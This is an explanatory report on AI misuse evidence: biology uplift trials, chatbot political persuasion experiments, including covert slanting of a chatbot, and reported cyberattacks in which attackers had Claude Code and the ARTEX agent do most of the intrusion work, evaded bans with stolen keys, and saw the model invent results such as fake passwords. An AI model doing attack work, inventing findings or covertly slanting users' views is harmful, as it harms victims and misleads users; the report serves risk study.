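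A gain of 1.42 at each of three independent stages would make finishing 2.9 times as likely, but the same statistical model estimates a gain of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together. One reason may be that the stages were not independent. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task, so anyone who succeeded at both the DNA task and the virus task had finished all three. If those two successes had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet group (0.18 × 0.12) and 3% of the AI group (0.16 × 0.18) would have finished. The real figures were two to three times as high, which suggests that a few able people did well at everything. In the five-stage example given earlier, better knowledge added almost nothing in that case. However, the nine people who finished are too few to confirm this explanation.

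### Newer models, better users and real attackers

The models used in the trial are out of date, so newer ones might help novices more. Scores on virology questions have risen a good deal since 2025, and better models and specialised biology tools can correct mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences. But nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected 7% of AI users to finish in such a repeat, which would be a very small change.

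Such trials are slow to repeat, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run this one. The work took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial finds a danger, the developer can strengthen the safeguards. METR acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed. Developers of open-weight models would need the result before publishing the weights.

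The participants may also have used AI badly. Although the models could examine photographs of an experiment, 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, but people who were stuck probably asked more questions, which would hide any benefit of heavier use. The trial measured what students with four hours of training got out of AI in the summer of 2025, and an experienced user could have got more.

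Students paid by the hour are also poor substitutes for someone determined to kill. An attacker might work for years, practise at home and trick a scientist into answering questions. But the participants, unlike an attacker, didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy materials, hide what they were doing or combine the separate tasks into one project. It is hard to say how these differences affect uplift, because extra time and motivation would also help an attacker who had only the internet.

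### The same question at a computer

A week after the laboratory results appeared, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, a much more striking result. The 57 participants did all the tasks on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Even with AI, the novices got most answers wrong, although the questions were too hard for most specialists as well.

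On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while expert virologists scored 22%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with AI, while experts scored 31%. Experts scored higher than novices with AI on the molecular biology questions, by 33% to 25%. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

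Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as the novices who could consult it. Most participants (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one after checking. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, so that result is less reliable.

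AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of the benefit elsewhere came from AI helping people find the right information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

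The trial had 57 participants, but the results for all the question sets come from only ten of them, who had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, worked on the coding tasks, and most did one each.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 90% of AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards do little to hinder misuse. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a safeguard. That seems right, since a model that answers exam questions about cell biology may still refuse to help plan an attack.

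### Why the two results are hard to combine

The figures 1.42 and 4.16 measure uplift on different kinds of task, so they aren't a low and a high estimate of the same thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift between written, computer-based and laboratory studies. A novice can get full marks on a question by copying a model's answer in seconds, but growing cells requires keeping them alive and uncontaminated for weeks, which no model can do for the novice.

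*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, concludes that AI is breaking down the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. This is probably true in general, but the laboratory results don't fully fit it. AI helped most with growing cells, which specialists had expected to be hard because it depends so much on practical skill. It helped least with assembling DNA, where much of the work was reading sequences and choosing the right pieces. Many novices who failed at this step lacked correct answers, and the models gave them wrong ones.

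Wrong answers from the AI models caused some of the failures in the laboratory trial. The next generation of models could therefore remove part of the obstacle even if novices' manual skills don't improve, which makes the trial less reassuring than it first looks.

Novices may not always have to do the physical work themselves either. The same commentary suggests that a novice could design an experiment with AI and then pay trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out, which neither trial tested. The laboratory would have to accept the order, so checks on customers would matter a great deal.

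### Trials with the models of 2026

In the largest trial so far, researchers again used written plans. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only the internet. Another used an unreleased frontier model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day, so the researchers could test whether AI is better at starting a plan or at improving one. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI, and each score combined four to six ratings.

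The researchers counted uplift as material only if AI improved both new and revised plans on the same measure, with each improvement statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. Of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans, only the radiological ones met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Experts nevertheless judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the biology plans and 69% of the chemical ones. So a model can teach well even when people's plans end up not much better than those they could have made using the internet.

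This test is strict. An improvement of 9% of the scale would not count, however certain it was, so failing the test doesn't mean that AI gave no help. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores also depend on experts' guesses about what would have worked. After Amazon responded to the radiological result with extra training and new filters, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Open-weight models have had less testing of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a five-hour trial in which 20 novices each used one of two such models. The median score was zero with both. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift, and because most participants scored zero, it provides little basis for comparing the two models.

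Anthropic has tested trained biologists, again on a written task rather than lab work. In November 2025, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a virology plan as those with only the internet, though their plans still contained errors serious enough to make them fail. In spring 2026, the company ran a similar trial with Mythos Preview. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the results.

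In a second trial, people with doctorates in biology tried to construct a scenario for a catastrophic attack. Anthropic reports that none of them produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model when it worked alone as an agent. But specialists in the relevant fields consistently produced largely feasible plans when they worked with the model. Anthropic says such specialists can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without the model, so their success doesn't show how much it added.

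In September 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether AI could replace specialist knowledge, using a defensive task. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. All five teams had the AI model, so the test can't separate its contribution from that of the biologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

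Anthropic also asked its own science fellows to try designing a harmful agent with the same model, Mythos 5.1. Reviewers rated the fellows' plans as only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers.

### Whether help to experts matters more

Critics say that novice trials study the wrong people, because experts know what to ask, catch more of the model's mistakes, and already have the practical skills that a chatbot can't provide. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has sped up the work of trained researchers but did so little for the students in their own trial. OpenAI's 2024 trial also found larger gains for biologists than for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. If the critics are right, models will be filling gaps in trained people's knowledge for some time before they can lead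 a beginner through a whole project.

Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. The earlier example had 800 people who would use a weapon of mass destruction given the chance. If one person in 2,000 has the relevant training, an average of only 0.4 of those 800 would be trained. If an untrained person has a one-in-a-million chance of completing the whole project and a trained person has a one-in-500 chance, the two groups are equally dangerous. A gap that large is plausible for a project with many difficult stages, but it would probably be smaller for an easier project, and untrained people would then matter more.

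This calculation leaves out groups and governments, which can recruit the experts they need, and it assumes that scientists are as likely as anyone else to want such a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that organised groups can turn information into practical ability by pooling their skills and equipment, while a lone attacker is still held back by the physical work. Insiders are a separate problem because they already work in a laboratory and can get around many of the checks that would stop an outsider.

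Experts and states may gain less than novices in relative terms and still become more dangerous. A skilled team whose chance of success rises from 20% to 30% gains ten percentage points, while a novice whose chance rises from 0.1% to 0.4% is four times as likely to succeed but gains only 0.3 points.

Agents could widen this difference. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that agents let experts test and improve far more biological designs than before. A trial of whether students can grow cells wouldn't measure that effect.

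On balance, the critics have the better argument about what to measure next. The laboratory trial gives some reassurance about a lone beginner using mid-2025 models, but it provides very little evidence about a team that already has a laboratory and lacks one kind of specialist.

Trials with experts are much harder to run. METR says that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that work closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. Experts also vary far more than beginners do, so a small trial could easily put the best ones in the same group. Researchers could avoid this by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this kind.

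## Experiments on political persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study directly than weapons development. Researchers have a chatbot argue with people about taxes or immigration, then check whether their opinions changed. These experiments are therefore much larger than the biology trials, and their main result is clearer. A conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions, often by more than a campaign advert does. Whether chatbots could swing an election depends largely on how many people would have such conversations without being paid.

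### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then exchange text messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to agree. The others, the control group, either have no conversation or chat about something nonpolitical. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the control group averages 50 afterwards and the chatbot group averages 60, the effect is ten points. Researchers need the control group to tell how much opinions would have changed anyway.

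A ten-point effect is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by ten points, or a fifth of them by fifty. Some researchers instead measure the share of people who support a policy, which can make the same change look larger. In one experiment described below, opinions moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12% of the scale's length, but the share of people on the chatbot's side rose by 21 percentage points. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

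Asking people how persuasive they found a message is a poor way to measure whether it changed their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings to assess its o1 model, because the ratings rarely match actual changes in opinion. Better studies measure those changes and contact participants again weeks later to see how much of the effect remains.

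### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion, in points |
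|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Open-weight models: a second model picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues gave them all the same later training. Among finished commercial models, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both. Its gain over the August 2024 version was also larger than the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing. The changes developers make after a model's initial training can therefore affect its persuasiveness more than its size does.

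The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. Having a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. The second method, which worked better, used another model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade someone most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For commercial models the gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

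Personalisation helped much less than people often fear, adding no more than one point in any version tested. In some tests the chatbot knew the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others the researchers also used details such as age, gender and party in training. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Their British study had almost 77,000 participants, so it was well placed to detect a difference of that size.

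Giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

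Only about 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate overall, and the settings that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Chatbots with those settings made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

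The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When told to make things up, a large Llama model became less accurate but no more persuasive. A filter that caught every false claim might therefore leave most of a chatbot's influence intact, especially since a chatbot can mislead with true claims by leaving out facts that weaken its case.

### A small open model trained to persuade

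Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, moved opinions by about six points on its own. When a second model picked its replies, the effect rose to about nine points, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with little computing power could therefore run a chatbot that persuades as well as a leading closed model from the year before.

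But the Llama model's replies were scored by a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained through OpenAI's own service. They had also collected tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Chen and colleagues calculated that a chat with a paid American participant costs $2.39, and at that rate 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000. A party or a government could afford that, but most individuals couldn't. On general tests, open-weight models have since overtaken OpenAI models far more capable than GPT-4o, so one of them could probably do the scoring now. If anyone published such a scoring model, others could use it without repeating the experiment.

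An operator may not need special training. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that single messages written by openly available models shifted opinions, even on divisive subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, but this lag therefore matters less for persuasion than for hacking, where a slightly weaker model may fail to break into the network.

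### Conversations with voters in three countries

*Nature* published a companion study on real elections on the same day. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and to stick to facts. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the effects on people who had initially opposed the chatbot's candidate:

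| Election | Participants | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, chatbot for Harris | More than 2,300 in both American groups | 3.9 |
| United States, chatbot for Trump | As above | 1.5 |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 |

The larger American effect was still about four times that of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. In another experiment, some 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effects were larger than in any of the elections. A likely explanation is that Americans had firm opinions about Trump and Harris but had thought much less about psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which is consistent with this explanation. A foreign government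 might therefore find it easier to sway voters in an obscure referendum than in a presidential race.

About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies. If the same fraction remained among the Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, their shift of 3.9 points shrank to about 1.3.

The study also gives stronger evidence that facts contribute to persuasion, since the chatbot became much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped it from using them. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stay factual.

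### Newer models against adverts and debaters

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and found the chatbots more persuasive. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for chatbots and an estimated 5.9 for a video. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page, so the researchers had to adapt a figure from their earlier experiment.

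Hackenburg's finding that instructing a model to use facts makes it more persuasive only partly held up. The same instruction helped Claude and Grok models but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. A technique that makes one model more persuasive may make another less so, and an operator would have to test it.

The closed models in the first of these two experiments also carried out the persuasion task in every conversation. Their safeguards evidently didn't block ordinary political advocacy, and it is hard to see how they could without also blocking help for legitimate campaigns. Publishing a model's weights therefore adds less to the risk from political persuasion than to the risk from hacking, because closed models refuse many hacking requests.

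Adverts are a modest standard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared AI with 56 leading competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
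| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. The debaters needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

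These results apply only to text. Canvassers have advantages in person that they lose in a text chat, and people don't expect to hear 294 words at a time in a doorstep conversation. But the effect extends beyond opinions. In a final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

For an influence operation, the saving in labour may matter as much as the extra persuasion. A government that used to pay fluent writers by the hour can now use a more persuasive AI model to hold thousands of conversations at once.

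### The price of one persuaded voter

A chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it, so Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of finding an audience as well as persuading it. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for the college-fees policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained roughly a month later. They used the 5-point effect in their cost estimates.

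Researchers spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation therefore cost $3.63 in advertising, plus about five cents for computing. If 5% of conversations produce a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a paid survey website, reduced it to $48.

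The cost estimate for ordinary campaigning is based on online video adverts that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. It assumes that an advert keeps only 1% of its survey effect, because people pay less attention at home than in a paid survey. Each view then has a 0.05% chance of gaining a lasting supporter, so each lasting supporter costs $100 ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

Chatbots look cheaper than adverts only because Chen and colleagues assumed that 1% of an advert's effect would survive outside the survey. That was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. With the median, an advert has a 0.7% chance of gaining a supporter, and the price per supporter falls from $100 to about $7. They also assumed that chatbots keep their full effect in the real world, but acknowledged that this may be too generous.

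| Share of survey effect kept outside the survey | Video advert | Chatbot, unpaid users |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts 1%, chatbots 100% (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $74 |
| Adverts 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $526 |

If adverts keep even 1.4% of their survey effect, they are as cheap as the unpaid chats. If a chatbot using a newer model is 1.5 times as persuasive as an advert, as in the 2026 experiment on college fees, and the advantage lasts, the $74 falls to about $49. Adverts would still be cheaper unless the most pessimistic expert was right.

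Chatbots are also difficult to use at scale. The second Meta advert, which offered $1, reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would, at that rate, produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 lasting supporters. At the prices they paid, this would cost about $4.2 million. A campaign of that size might well get a lower response rate, because their advert came from a university, and people tend to trust universities more than unknown sponsors.

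Computing accounts for five cents of the $3.68 cost of persuading a voter, so even a free model would lower that cost by only about 1%. Wider access to AI makes persuasion cheaper mainly for someone who already has an audience, such as a party with a mailing list or an operator with thousands of established accounts.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot could secretly instruct it to slant its answers, and users might talk to it every day for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building a chatbot service and paying 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the service, some participants received a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when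 the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had a single openly persuasive conversation instead.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert version shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open one by 21. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

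The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. Even fewer people would have seen one if the service had not been changed to steer them towards economic topics. But the rarity of mentions explains only part of the difference in effect between the covert and open conversations. After adjusting for people who never received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated a covert effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark probably persuades much less than a sustained argument.

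The risk that users will notice limits how hard a company can make its chatbot argue. Even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The result is less reassuring when people choose to discuss the subject themselves. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that shift remained three weeks later. Such conversations about elections are rare for now. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%. Even a small percentage can be many people on a service with hundreds of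 millions of users, and the percentage may grow as people use chatbots for more of their decisions.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get users along with it, so they are in a worse position than the company in this experiment. They might do better by releasing a slanted model and hoping that other companies build it into their products. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they note that slanting a model through training might have a larger effect.

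### From an experiment to an election

Suppose a campaign shows the paid Meta advert to all 10 million voters in a country. At the response rate Chen and colleagues found, about 88,000 would have a conversation, and 5% of those, or 4,400, would still hold the new opinion a month later. The number would probably be smaller for a presidential candidate. If the lasting shift is 1.3 points, as estimated above for Trump supporters, and each point changes one vote per hundred people, the conversations would change about 1,150 votes. Either number could decide an extremely close contest, but most elections have wider margins.

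Both numbers could easily be too high. People who take surveys for money may be more willing to listen than the average voter, and Chen and colleagues found that Prolific users looked more persuadable in their transcripts than people recruited through Meta. The most persuadable voters may also be the hardest to reach. People who knew little about politics changed their minds most in experiments by Lin and colleagues, but Velez and colleagues expect that those who raise politics with a chatbot will be the most politically engaged people, whose opinions are hard to change.

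The studies that contacted people again found that at least a third of the persuasive effect remained after about a month. A campaign can also limit fading by holding its conversations in the final days before a vote, though it would pay more for them because advertising prices tend to rise as an election approaches.

An operator can avoid having to start conversations by writing posts and messages, which people only have to read. The static messages that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 had about 67% to 70% of the effect of a conversation. But those readers were also paid for their attention, while a social media post competes with everything else on the screen. Some influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, so their operators apparently see some value in these conversations even though they are hard to start.

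Rival campaigns will use the same tools, so their efforts should partly cancel out. The experiments also gave each person only one side of the argument, while voters in a real election also hear the other side from opponents, friends and the news. But the two sides may not be equally persuasive. In the American experiment, the chatbot for Harris moved people who opposed her more than twice as far as the chatbot for Trump moved people who opposed him. A side with better arguments or a larger audience could still gain.

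Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, describes a more pessimistic possibility, in which each side searches for facts that support it, invents them when there are none, and eventually tries to corrupt the institutions that produce reliable information. The accuracy results make this plausible, since chatbots told to produce more facts produced more false ones. Voters might then keep roughly the same preferences but have worse information.

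### Correcting false beliefs

The same method can make people better informed. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than open conversation had on opinions about basic income in their own experiment. Waldron describes another study in which such conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to have changed their minds, rather than special trust in machines.

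A chatbot's persuasiveness depends partly on whether people trust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, with instructions not to invent evidence. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A campaign that wanted to protect a false belief could therefore attack the chatbot's reputation instead of answering its arguments.

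Like campaigning, correcting false beliefs is limited by a shortage of willing listeners, since someone who is sure of a conspiracy theory has little reason to ask a chatbot to dispute it. AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues in their 2026 study. Unlike a covert operator, a health service or an election authority can identify itself openly, and it may already have people who come to it with questions.

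## Reports of real cyberattacks that used AI

Criminals and spies already use AI against real victims, so evidence about hacking can come from actual attacks as well as from experiments and simulated networks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a list that the security writer Daniel Miessler compiles from published reports, had 289 entries by 17 November 2026, of which 177 were from that year. The reports vary widely in quality, and most come from someone who saw only part of what happened.

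### Who sees an attack

The developer of a hosted AI service can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but it often can't see the damage or what the attacker did with other tools. A security firm investigating a break-in can see which machines the intruder reached, but it may have to infer the use of AI from the style of the code or the speed of the attack. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of AI use, though ordinary attack software can be fast too. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's new official term for AI.) Governments receive reports from many victims but publish few details.

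Companies also gain from stressing the danger. Google used *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) to announce its latest findings on automated attacks and to promote its AI defence product. Anthropic advertises in its reports how well it catches misuse, but it also admits that its models helped criminals, which makes the reports somewhat more believable.

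*AI Hacking Incidents* covers 289 cases and grades the evidence for AI use as confirmed in 146, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. A case can be graded confirmed on the word of a single company. Only 57 of the cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

### The extortion and espionage cases of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a hacker who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for it. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the scheme hit at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and other health care providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic was the only source for the case.

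The second case came three months later. In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic attributed the attacks with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese government. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and Claude Code did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). People chose the targets and approved the important steps.

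Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

Some security researchers thought the evidence was thin. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same intruders in their own networks, so outsiders could not check the attribution or the 80–90% figure. The figure is also hard to interpret because choosing a target may take a person only a few minutes, a tiny share of the work, even though that choice determines who is harmed.

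### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) addresses part of this criticism. It includes technical traces for several groups, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. The report covers attacks Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and says they are not typical.

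| Attacker | Targets | Outcome | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Stole mail from at least eight organisations, and drone technology | Automated much of the operation, while a person chose each target |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | One affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single supplier | Nearly all the work in that theft |
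| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | About 50 organisations | Took student data from a company and citizens' records from a government agency | Searched for software flaws around the clock |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including European parties, media and think tanks | Got into at least 14 | Managed other agents and helped build the tools |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stole customers' AI credentials, but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted | Ran attacks and adapted them to each target |

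The Russian case matters most for international security. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach travelling Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers working for the Russian state.

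Several of these attackers paid nothing for their computing because they used stolen keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a paid AI account. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys make bans less effective because the activity seems to come from a legitimate customer, and an attacker who loses one key can switch to another. They also let someone with little money act like a well-funded attacker for a while.

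In all the hacking cases, the attackers used ordinary Claude models rather than Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 has matched one of these ordinary models on short hacking tasks, so some of the attackers could probably have continued without Claude.

### ARTEX and the attacks on governments

The largest group of recent cases involves ARTEX, a free, open-source program for testing network security. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July 2026. Such programs let a language model work as an attacking agent, often against many targets at once. The model ARTEX relies on could be closed or open-weight.

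JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the FBI's November alert, which describes how attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions. They stole personal information on about 67,000 people.

The other main cases are espionage. Microsoft said in October that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX after compromising ConnectWise, an American software supplier. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security firm CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. That group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine of them.

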